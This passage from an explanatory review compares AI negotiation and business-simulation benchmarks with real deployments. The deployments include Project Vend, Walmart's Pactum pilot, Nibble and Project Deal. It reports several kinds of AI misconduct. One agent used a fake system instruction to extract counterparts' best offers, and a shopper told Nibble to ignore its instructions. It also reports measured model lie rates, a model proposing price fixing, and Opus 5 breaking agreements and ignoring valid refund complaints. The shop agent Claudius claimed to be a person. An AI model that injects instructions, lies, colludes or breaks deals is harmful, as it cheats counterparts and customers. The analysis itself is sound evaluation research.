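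The competition also doesn't establish that warmth caused the better results. Participants wrote their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. The large number of negotiations doesn't solve this problem, because they involved only 451 agents. Every agent also ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, so the penalty for coldness may be specific to that model. MIT Sloan quotes Curhan as concluding that success against an AI may still require acting like a human, but results from one small model released in 2024 are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

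### When a model fills in the questionnaire

The subjective-value scores in the competition came from the opposing agents, which answered the questionnaire after each negotiation. These scores are harder to interpret than scores from people. Curhan and colleagues argue that subjective value matters in people because good feelings are worth having, people often have only their feelings to tell them how well they did, and those feelings affect later dealings. Whether a language model has feelings worth counting is an open question, and the competition didn't address it. An agent in a scored exercise can look up how well it did. And no agent met the same counterpart again with any memory of the first meeting, so its questionnaire answers couldn't affect a later deal.

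The score could still predict how a person would have felt. Vaccaro and colleagues compared ratings by AI with ratings by people and found a correlation of 0.576, which they take as a sign that their findings apply to negotiations involving people. This means the AI's ratings account for about a third of the variation in the human ones. Noise in both sets of ratings probably lowers the correlation. If each set had a reliability of 0.8, for example, the underlying correlation would be 0.72.

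A systematic difference between models' ratings and people's would be a bigger problem. If thanks and compliments raise models' ratings more than people's, an agent that gushes will rank too high, however many negotiations the organisers run. Checking for this requires a validation study in which people negotiate with agents ranging from warm to cold and fill in the questionnaire themselves.

One entry, "Inject+Voss", shows how much a model's reactions can differ from a person's. It sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one, and assuring them that the reply would stay hidden. Counterparts complied, and the agent used their answers to demand better terms. It was among the best at claiming value, so an arena that scored only surplus would have placed it near the top. However, it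 ranked in the bottom 12% on counterpart subjective value, which lowered its overall place. The lower place was appropriate, since the trick would probably fail with people, like the fake administrator's command in Diplomacy. But it was partly luck, because a politer version of the trick might have scored well on both measures.

A high rating doesn't prove that the counterpart got a fair deal, either. Another successful entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned "to get every drop of value" from the deal. MIT Sloan reports that it did well on both value claimed and counterpart subjective value. People rarely find out what the other side would have accepted, as Curhan and colleagues point out, so they can be pleased with a poor deal and rate it highly on the questionnaire. An arena that rewards subjective value should therefore report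 it alongside the split of the surplus, so readers can see whether an agent pleased its counterparts by treating them well or by flattering them.

### Lying and reputation in PieArena

PieArena comes closer to measuring conduct. Zhu and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts, without knowing which models had written them, and judge whether each side lied and how good a reputation it deserved. The judge's lie rates were about 11% for Grok 4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

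Models often lied more when haggling over a single price than when they had several issues to trade. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 6% with several issues to 47% with price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who can discuss only price resort to claims the other side can't check, such as rising costs or a rival quote. How honest a model looks may therefore depend on which exercises the arena includes.

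They also compared the two sides of each negotiation. Negotiators tended to get a larger share of the surplus when they lied more than their counterpart, and a smaller share when they had a better reputation score than their counterpart. An increase of one standard deviation in the lie-rate gap was associated with 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus, and the same increase in the reputation gap with 1.8 points less.

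These effects are small. If the counterpart's behaviour stays the same, going from never lying to always lying corresponds to only 3.2 points. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would correspond to about one point. Reputation scores ran from the mid-0.5s to about 0.65, and that whole range corresponds to roughly 2 points.

They are also only associations. A model that bargains hard may bluff more and concede less, and it could earn its larger share by conceding less rather than by bluffing. The link with reputation is even harder to interpret, because the judge could see how each negotiation went. If it marked down whichever side pushed for more, a larger share would go with a worse score even if no real counterpart would have minded. Zhu and colleagues checked the judge against human annotations and other models, but acknowledge that some bias may remain. The judge's scores are also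 predictions of reputation, since nobody had to decide whether to deal with these agents again.

Despite this association, a capable model can apparently get better deals than a weak one and also have a better reputation. GPT-5 ranked first in PieArena and had one of the two highest reputation scores, while ERNIE 4.5 ranked last and had one of the two lowest. This can be true even if pressing harder in a given negotiation loses a model some goodwill.

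PieArena and the MIT competition both suggest that agreeable negotiators get slightly less from the deals they make, and the MIT results suggest that they also make more deals. The two seem to conflict because warmth went with better results overall in the MIT competition. But PieArena's associations are based on shares of the surplus, so they leave out talks that failed. When failed talks were left out of the MIT data, warm agents earned fewer points there too.

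### One deal or many

Whether goodwill is worth a smaller share depends on how often the two sides will meet. Suppose that each deal between a buyer and a supplier creates a surplus of 100. Agent H drives a hard bargain and takes 65 of it for the buyer, but after each deal the supplier is willing to deal again only 60% of the time. Agent F takes 50, and its suppliers return 90% of the time. Once a supplier leaves, the buyer gets nothing more. If each agent takes a share $s$ per deal and its suppliers return with probability $r$, its expected total over as many as $n$ deals is

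$$s\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = s\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

| Possible deals | Agent H | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 50 |
| 2 | 104 | 95 |
| 3 | 127 | 136 |
| 5 | 150 | 205 |
| 10 | 162 | 326 |

H wins every comparison of single deals and would rank first in an arena that scored them. F is ahead by the third deal and earns twice as much over ten deals. The figures are invented, but even if an arena measured H's 65 and F's 50 with perfect accuracy, a buyer who needed a long-term supplier would choose the wrong agent by following its ranking.

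In many purchases, though, such as a used chair bought from a stranger or most house sales, the buyer will probably never meet the seller again. Surplus is the right measure for such a buyer, and penalizing an agent for leaving the seller slightly annoyed would lead the buyer to choose a worse one. PieArena's share of the surplus and the MIT competition's value claimed are reasonable scores for these cases, provided they also count talks that end without a deal.

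The same reply covers some repeated purchases, because the example assumes that the buyer can never replace a lost supplier. If the buyer can replace one at a cost of $c$, H averages $65 - 0.4c$ per deal and F averages $50 - 0.1c$. H is then better whenever a replacement costs less than 50, which is half the surplus from one deal. This may be true for a firm buying standard screws in a crowded market, but not for a firm that depends on one maker of a specialised part or one whose conduct other suppliers will hear about.

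No single score can serve all these buyers, so an arena would be more useful if it separately published how often an agent reaches a deal, how much it gets when it does, and how often counterparts agree to deal with it again. The last measure is missing from both PieArena and the MIT competition. Organisers could add it by letting counterparts remember earlier rounds and choose whom to face next, as the students chose their teammates. If the counterparts were models, organisers would still need to check the return rates against people's, because those rates decide which agent is better in the example.

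## Short games and long-running strategic tasks

Most arena tasks are shorter than dealing with the same supplier ten times. A bargaining match ends after a few turns and a fast game of Diplomacy after a few hours, while a business may have to run for years.

Running a business is a different kind of task from playing a short game. A shopkeeper orders stock before knowing what will sell and usually can't send it back. The sales figures arrive days or weeks later and also reflect weather and holidays, so they are a noisy sign of whether the order was sensible. The shopkeeper has to remember what is on order and what went wrong last month, and may have to change goals when the market moves. *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark built around a simulated marketplace, adds that business decisions affect one another and that the world changes whether or not the agent acts.

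### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, a single wrong step ruins the task, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. With a success rate of 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
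| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Two agents that perform similarly in a ten-step game could perform very differently in a long task. A short game may also rank them by cleverness when the long task depends more on avoiding mistakes.

Errors may not be independent, though. If each initial error sets off nine more, an average error rate of 1% means a new burst starts about once every 1,000 steps. About 90% of 100-step runs would then contain no errors, and the rest would go badly wrong. An agent can also notice and repair a mistake, and few businesses fail because of one bad order.

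In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that models' errors led to further errors. They gave each model \$500 and a simulated vending machine, which it had to stock by emailing suppliers while paying a \$2 daily fee. Failures usually began when a model assumed that an order had already arrived on the morning it was due. The attempt to restock failed, and the model did something else instead of waiting a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing \$2 fee to the FBI. The same model finished with an average of \$2,218 over five runs, compared with \$844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended at \$476.

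Limited memory doesn't fully explain these breakdowns. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of their history, plus any notes they kept. Across nine models, the day this memory filled up had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day sales stopped.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still repeat mistakes. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated network of 20 vending machines. On day 163 of one run, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for more units of a product than the warehouse held, and then corrected itself. On day 168 it made the same four requests again.

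### Estimating who is winning in Civilization

Long games also produce few results. In Civilization V, players develop rival civilisations over hundreds of turns, and an eight-player game has one winner, so a ranking based on wins alone would need a great many games. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each game by estimating every player's chance of winning on every turn.

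The study covered 307 games with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six open models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.5. Each model chose which kind of victory to pursue (conquest, science, culture or diplomacy), picked technologies and policies, and set priorities such as how aggressively to fight. The game's built-in program then moved the units.

The researchers trained several statistical estimators on these games and on others without language models. For each player, they averaged the estimated chances of winning, giving later turns more weight, and compared the result with that of the strongest player in the game. They turned these comparisons into Bradley–Terry ratings, and checked the method in three ways:

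- For predictive validity, they tested the estimators on games left out of training. Given one eventual winner and one loser, the main estimator assigned the winner a higher chance about 86.5% of the time. The game's own score managed 82.5%.
- For construct validity, they checked whether the estimators relied on plausible signs of success. Growth and diplomatic influence mattered, but measures of war mattered little even in games won by conquest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the score already reflects military success and that a snapshot of one turn misses the course of a war.
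- For convergent validity, they rated the players separately with seven estimators. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.925.

All three checks use only results from the game. The first shows that the estimates forecast who will win at Civilization, but it doesn't test whether they predict strategic ability elsewhere. The third compares seven ways of analysing the same games, all fitted to the same winners, so high agreement was likely. A stricter test of convergent validity would compare the models' rankings with those from a different strategic task. Chen and colleagues warn against generalising the results to real-world competence.

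The ratings also changed when a weaker model summarised the military, economic and diplomatic situation for the models. These briefings raised Kimi's rating from 1436 to 1503 and Qwen's from 1421 to 1496, but lowered Claude's from 1497 to 1398. This moved Claude from first to last of the three, although it played only 28 games. No model consistently beat the built-in strategy program, which was rated 1500. A version that chose technologies and policies at random was rated 1339.

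Most models changed their intended route to victory two to six times a game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in program. The models usually switched when their chances were already poor. They may have reacted too late or been sensibly persistent, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two.

### A business-school exercise

Business school students practise strategy in long simulation games. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (*Strategy Science*, 2026), Allen and McDonald propose using these simulations as benchmarks. They tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, in which the player manages a battery company for eight simulated years. An established technology brings in about 80% of revenue at the start but will decline. A newer one needs years of research spending before it attracts many customers, and might then grow very quickly. The player sets prices, forecasts sales and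 divides a small research budget, and can be fired for bad forecasts or repeated losses.

Models might have known how to win Back Bay Battery from published teaching materials. When asked, four of six models gave detailed answers that matched those materials. Allen and McDonald therefore renamed the company, technologies and customers, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six could give useful advice about the renamed version.

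Each run's score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average first-attempt score of 249 MBA students. Several newer and generally stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. GPT-5, for instance, earned high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one. Up to early 2025, models that scored higher on a graduate-level science exam also tended to do better in the simulation, but among the latest models tested, those with higher exam scores tended to do worse.

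The reversal is a reason not to use general benchmarks to predict strategic skill, but the lower-ranked models may not have had worse strategies. The simulation doesn't specify whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth, so the ranking depends on the weights the researchers chose. In an invented example, one model scores 0.9 on profit, 0.3 on revenue and 0.1 on new technology, while another scores 0.6 on all three. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.60 to 0.43. If profit counts for two-thirds and the others a sixth each, the first wins by 0.67 to 0.60.

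To test whether the newer models had misunderstood the aim, Allen and McDonald reran the simulation with instructions to focus on the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the best older models had done with the original instructions. The older models overinvested in the new technology and got fired much sooner. Changing the prompt therefore reversed the trend, with newer models generally doing better than older ones.

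The exercise is also designed so that the best results usually come from balancing the old technology with early, sustained investment in the new one. A real company can follow that strategy and find that the new technology never works. High scores may therefore partly reflect agreement with the designers about how markets develop.

The students are a loose comparison, and Allen and McDonald treat their scores only as context. The students' course covered technological disruption, which probably helped them, and they worked unsupervised, so some may have used AI despite instructions not to. Beating them also wouldn't show that a model could run a company, since whether business games predict even human careers is a separate question.

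### From a simulated vending machine to a real shop

Vending machines allow a more direct comparison, because Andon Labs has worked on both simulated and real ones. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

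Claudius lost money, largely because of how it dealt with customers. They talked it into discount codes, and it gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It bought many more metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It did not pursue an offer of \$100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost \$15 online. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

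The original Vending-Bench could not have revealed this weakness because its simulated customers couldn't ask for discounts. It used a formula to calculate sales from prices, weather and the day of the week. However, Anthropic's staff were harder to deal with than ordinary customers, because many deliberately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

Other failures resembled those in the simulation. Claudius told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Over one night, it began claiming to be a person who could deliver goods wearing a blue blazer, and it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. The simulation had shown that long-running agents could lose track of their situation, but nobody could have predicted these particular failures from it.

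A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers, browse supplier websites and collect payment in advance. Its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

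Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. It also added a second agent as chief executive, which worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its faults.

Claudius remained easy to mislead. It was ready to agree on a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until a colleague pointed out that American law bans such contracts. It also offered someone a security job at \$10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let *The Wall Street Journal* reporters test a machine in their newsroom, the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

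The improvement between phases can't be credited to the newer models alone. Anthropic changed the tools, instructions and division of work during the same period, and its staff grew tired of pressing for deals. Running the shop with the old model and the new tools would have helped separate these causes.

### Newer simulations and newer shops

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, and draws on lessons from real deployments. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 started with \$500 and finished with just over \$8,000 on average, compared with just under \$5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro.

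In the arena version, several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. The leading model has changed as new ones have entered. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays the April result from OpenAI's chief executive, who is not a neutral source. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a contest between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, \$11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

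According to a TechCrunch report relayed by TechFeed, Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and ignored complaints that deserved refunds. Claudius had erred in the opposite direction, giving customers too much, so someone predicting its behaviour from arena results might have wrongly expected a ruthless shopkeeper. But the models, instructions and customers all differed, so the contrast doesn't show that the same model behaves differently in simulation and in reality. Petersson, of Andon Labs, notes that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell simulation from reality.

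AutoVend, published in October 2026, addresses one common weakness of simulations by basing demand on real sales. Shi and colleagues used six months of records from 99 vending machines and tested their demand model on 67 machines over an eight-week period they had excluded when fitting it. Simulated total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure, and weekly forecasts for individual machines were more accurate than using the previous four weeks' average.

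Five models then managed 20 simulated machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The table shows each model's average final assets over three runs and how much its assets grew per dollar spent on running it.

| Manager | Final assets (yuan) | Growth per dollar (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 211,000 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 31,010 |
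| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 1,920 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a program that applied standard stock-control rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, but its machines were empty on a quarter of the days. Ranking by growth per dollar would put DeepSeek first, but that would be poor advice for most owners. Judging from the figures, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about \$240 a run and DeepSeek about \$3, but GPT-6.1 Sol earned about 175,000 yuan more.

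Shi and colleagues checked the simulation against real sales by replaying the products that real operators had stocked, at standard prices. They assumed how strongly customers respond to price changes and did not validate this against data. A model managing the machines sets its own prices, so its score depends on this untested assumption. None of the five models ran a real machine, and all the runs took place in one simulated world.

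Andon Labs has moved on to larger businesses. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and filling the shelves. Bloomberg covered one of Luna's mistakes in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

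In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a Stockholm café with no stove. When told of the problem, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A simulation that offers an agent only suitable products would not reveal such errors.

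### Why the results can't be matched by model

This evidence is not enough to compare simulated and real results model by model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the first shop but does not appear in the original Vending-Bench results. In the second phase, Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 did the work while their tools kept changing. The shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm sell different things to different people, so even if their agents' models had simulation scores, a difference in profit could come from the location or the type of business.

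*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) notes that robotics has mature methods for studying gaps between simulation and reality, and argues that researchers should apply them to AI agents. A modest version for shops would rotate five models through five similar locations, a month at a time, so that each model runs every shop once. Tools, instructions and starting stock would stay the same. A significant rank correlation requires at least five models, so more would be better.

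The researchers would also need to record every correction by human staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna's two full-time employees work for Andon Labs. In Stockholm, the baristas display Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. If staff prevent more mistakes in one shop than in another, the difference in profits will partly reflect the staff's work.

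## AI negotiators in commercial and real-money use

Claudius ran a shop, which involves stocking, pricing and luck as well as negotiation. Some companies use AI systems that only negotiate, with suppliers, shoppers or car dealers. These counterparts gain or lose real money by the deal, unlike the students who bargained with GPT-5. But companies publish results from these negotiations mainly to show that a product works, and they often leave out the information researchers need to judge how well the AI bargained.

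### What a field result needs

A field result is a usable criterion for an arena if it meets five requirements:

- The company assigns cases to negotiators at random. If human buyers keep the difficult suppliers for themselves, the AI looks good because it got the easy ones.
- People, an older system or another model handle similar cases over the same period. A saving of 3% is no achievement if a human buyer would have saved 4%.
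- The company reports failures, including counterparts who never replied. A negotiator that closes only the easiest deals can have excellent average terms.
- Readers know how the counterparts came to take part, because volunteers may be unusually willing to deal with a machine.
- Someone checks how the contract turned out. A supplier that agreed to a low price may deliver late or cancel.

Validating an arena also requires testing several models in this way, not just one or two.

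### Walmart's suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms with little or no negotiation. In January 2021, Walmart began a three-month pilot in Canada that used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with such suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, 2022), by Remko Van Hoek, the Walmart executive Michael DeWitt and two co-authors, describes the pilot.

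The pilot covered goods and services that Walmart uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Walmart's buyers chose the suppliers and wrote scenarios, which became structured scripts. A person at the supplier then worked through the script in a chat window at their own pace. The chatbot sought later payment or a discount for early payment. In return, it could replace Walmart's right to end the contract without notice with a notice period of 30, 60 or 90 days. It could also offer some suppliers more business in exchange for lower prices. Both sides could therefore gain by trading one issue for another, as in PieArena's hiring exercise.

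Walmart invited about 100 suppliers to negotiate with the chatbot, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89, in 11 days on average. Walmart had estimated that the system would pay for itself at 20%. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. In later use, including in the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached and saved 3%.

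Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) wrongly gives the 64% as a share of the 100 suppliers invited. The 1.5% saving may cover only the suppliers that agreed. If so, and if all the suppliers were of similar size, the saving across everyone invited was $0.89 \times 0.64 \times 1.5\%$, or about 0.85%.

The pilot had no comparison group, and Walmart's buyers chose suppliers partly because they seemed likely to welcome a negotiation. In practice, the alternative was no negotiation at all. That baseline is sensible for Walmart, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than they saved, but it is very low for judging bargaining skill, since any concession counts as a success. Procurement Magazine (2026) still describes most suppliers as companies that nobody negotiates with.

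MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* compares automated with traditional negotiation and reports that Walmart's international division gained at least 5% in additional value on over \$7 billion of spending. But it counts online auctions as automated negotiation, so competition between suppliers may explain much of the gain. Buyers could also opt out of automation if they documented their reasons. If they opted out where they expected it to do badly, the comparison is biased towards the software.

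Suppliers' reactions are similarly hard to interpret. In the pilot, 83% of the suppliers interviewed found the system easy to use and liked being able to make counter-offers, though MIT Sloan Management Review later reported 67% for ease of use and 83% for counter-offers. The researchers interviewed only suppliers that had reached a deal. Even among these, several would have preferred to meet face to face, and others wanted a shorter script that let them go back a step. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* relays that about 75% of suppliers prefer the chatbot to a human buyer, and Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* claims 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms.

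By contrast, Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sondern and others in which people imagining a job negotiation expected less trust and lower subjective value with an AI counterpart than with a person. The two findings needn't conflict, since Sondern's participants only imagined negotiating, while small suppliers that had never negotiated with Walmart may have welcomed any chance to do so.

Walmart's early results are also weak evidence about language models. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the chatbot's outcomes "deterministic" because buyers decided in advance which trade-offs it could accept. By choosing those trade-offs, people supplied part of the negotiating skill.

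More recent information comes mostly from the vendor, Pactum, which says that more than 50 large companies use its software, that Honeywell has run over 2,500 negotiations with it, and that customers typically cut costs by 1% to 7%. Pactum gives no baseline for the savings. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's website for the claim that Walmart still uses the system. According to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart's AI settles restocking terms without human approval for frequently bought goods with low profit margins. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement, so the results depend partly on its staff.

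### Haggling with shoppers

Nibble, a chatbot from a British company of the same name, haggles with online shoppers. Digital Commerce 360 has unusually detailed figures for it from Industry West, an American furniture retailer. Shoppers there can click a button to negotiate a price, and the retailer sets the largest discount Nibble may give on each product. A shopper who reaches a deal with Nibble gets a discount code that lasts 48 hours.

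Of the shoppers who started a negotiation, 28% reached an agreement, and 11% of those went on to buy. Per 1,000 negotiations, that is 280 agreements and about 31 sales. A bargaining arena would count all 280 agreements as successes because its deals are final, but these shoppers could take the code and leave without buying.

The average discount was below the 20% that Industry West offers new customers for their email address. This is encouraging, but the retailer had no control group to show how many shoppers would have bought without haggling, and the bot's effect on profit depends on that number. Suppose each sale is of a \$500 item that cost the shop \$300, at a 15% discount. After Nibble's fee of 2% of the sale, the shop makes \$116.50 per item, or about \$3,600 on 31 sales. At full price it makes \$200 per item, so if more than 18 of the 1,000 shoppers would have paid full price, the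 shop would have earned more without the bot. Industry West could test this by showing the button to a random half of its visitors.

Most of the other evidence on Nibble comes from its founders. In Docusign's *Using AI to Create a Great Customer Experience*, they claim that the repeat-order rate is about 10% higher among customers who use the bot, and that 85% of people who try it prefer haggling this way. The bot may not have caused the extra orders, because people who enjoy haggling are more likely to try it and perhaps also to come back for another bargain.

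Nibble also shows how a deployed product can differ from the model inside it. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a software engineer who told the bot to ignore its instructions and sell him a £940 mattress for £500. It refused, and he eventually paid £870. Another shopper got a price of £862. One of Nibble's founders said nobody who tried to trick it had succeeded. A similar trick got agents in the MIT competition to reveal their best offers, but a shop can build its lowest price into the software so that the model can't go below it. Such limits make the product safer and narrow the differences between models, since weak and strong negotiators have the same price floor.

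AI can also negotiate for the buyer, as with the agent that CarEdge, an American company, sells to haggle with car dealers. Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle down* (2025) reports the company's claim that the agent saves users over \$1,000 on average. In one example, it brought a Toyota down from the dealer's first quote of \$37,356 to \$35,600. Dealers are experienced human negotiators, so this is a harder test than most. But many buyers get something off a first quote by themselves, and CarEdge charges for the agent to attract serious shoppers. A fair comparison would randomly assign some of those shoppers to haggle for themselves.

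### The Xianyu selling agent

Xianyu is a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, where sellers often miss a sale because they reply too late. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that replies for them. One part works out the buyer's offer price, which can be tricky when the offer is "20% off". Another part chooses a move, such as rejecting or countering, based on what the buyer might do next. It also picks a sales technique at random, such as offering a free gift or creating urgency. A third part writes the message.

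Kong and colleagues, who work for Xianyu's owner, Alibaba, write that thousands of sellers have tested FishBargain and that it helps them make more deals. But the paper gives no sales figures from those sellers. Its results come from test conversations in which GPT-4o judged whether a sale had occurred and at what price.

| Version | Conversations ending in a sale | Seller's share of the gap between lowest and listed price |
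|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With the price reader only | 68.2% | 14.9% |
| Full FishBargain | 69.3% | 15.4% |

The paper describes a higher share as better for the buyer, but its formula makes it better for the seller. If a seller lists something at 100 yuan and would accept as little as 80, the plain model sells it for about 81 on average and FishBargain for about 83. Nearly all of this improvement comes from reading the buyer's price correctly. Choosing moves and sales techniques, which seems closer to negotiating skill, adds very little. Human raters partly agreed. They preferred FishBargain's replies to the plain model's in all 100 sampled conversations, but only by 50% to 44% over those of the version with just the price reader.

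### Project Deal

Unlike the commercial cases, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) assigned each person's model at random and reported how the model affected prices. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had \$100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's Slack without consulting the employees.

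Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In Runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the runs differed or which one was real until they finished a survey. Run A was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000, and participants then brought in their things and exchanged them.

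Project Deal involved real goods, but AIs did all the bargaining, so it resembles an arena in which the prizes belong to people. The comparison between models is further removed from real trade because it depends on Runs B and C, where the agents agreed on sales but nobody handed anything over. This probably didn't affect how the agents bargained, since all four runs used the same listings and instructions.

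People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku ($p = 0.001$). Across all four runs, an Opus seller got \$2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid \$2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price of \$20.05. Some individual differences were larger. In one run an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for \$65, and in another a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for \$38.

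How much an owner gains from having Opus depends on which model the other side uses. If both the buyer and the seller switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects on price nearly cancel, and the price rises by only about \$0.23. The advantage of two extra deals might also shrink, because some of those deals may have been ones that Haiku users lost. Anthropic adds that the agents chose whom to trade with, so part of Opus's price advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than from bargaining.

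Owners didn't clearly notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was fair to both sides. They were slightly, but not significantly, more satisfied with Opus's deals. In the survey, owners also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

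Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The ranking is weak evidence for this. With 28 people, the result would be significant only if at least 20 preferred the same model. If 61% of all owners would prefer the Opus result, as 17 of these 28 did, a study of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. A couple of dollars on a used item is also easy to overlook. Still, participants could see all four results side by side, which a real customer cannot do, and over a third of those 28 preferred the Haiku result. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a poor guide to which agent gets better prices.

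Instructions to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about \$6 more per item, but mostly because they set higher asking prices. Anthropic says the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers assigned models at random while people chose their own instructions. Aggressive bargaining may also work differently against other counterparts. In *Brave new procurement deals*, students and professional negotiators played suppliers facing a ChatGPT-based buyer, and a competitive version of the buyer got larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one.

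Anthropic notes that its results are similar to earlier findings on model size, apparently those in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), where language models bargained with each other over real consumer products without any actual sales. The similarity suggests that replacing a list of products with people's own belongings doesn't change which model wins. But both studies only compared models with each other, and Project Deal included just two, from one developer. In PieArena's price-haggling exercise, GPT-5 came first and Opus 4.5 came eleventh of 13. Adding GPT-5 agents to the office market would have tested whether that ranking held there. Including people who did their own haggling would have shown whether using either model was better than having no agent.

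### Testing several models on real customers

Judged by the five requirements, Project Deal is the strongest of the four main cases, but it lacks human bargainers.

| | Random assignment | Comparison | Failures reported | Choice of counterparts | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
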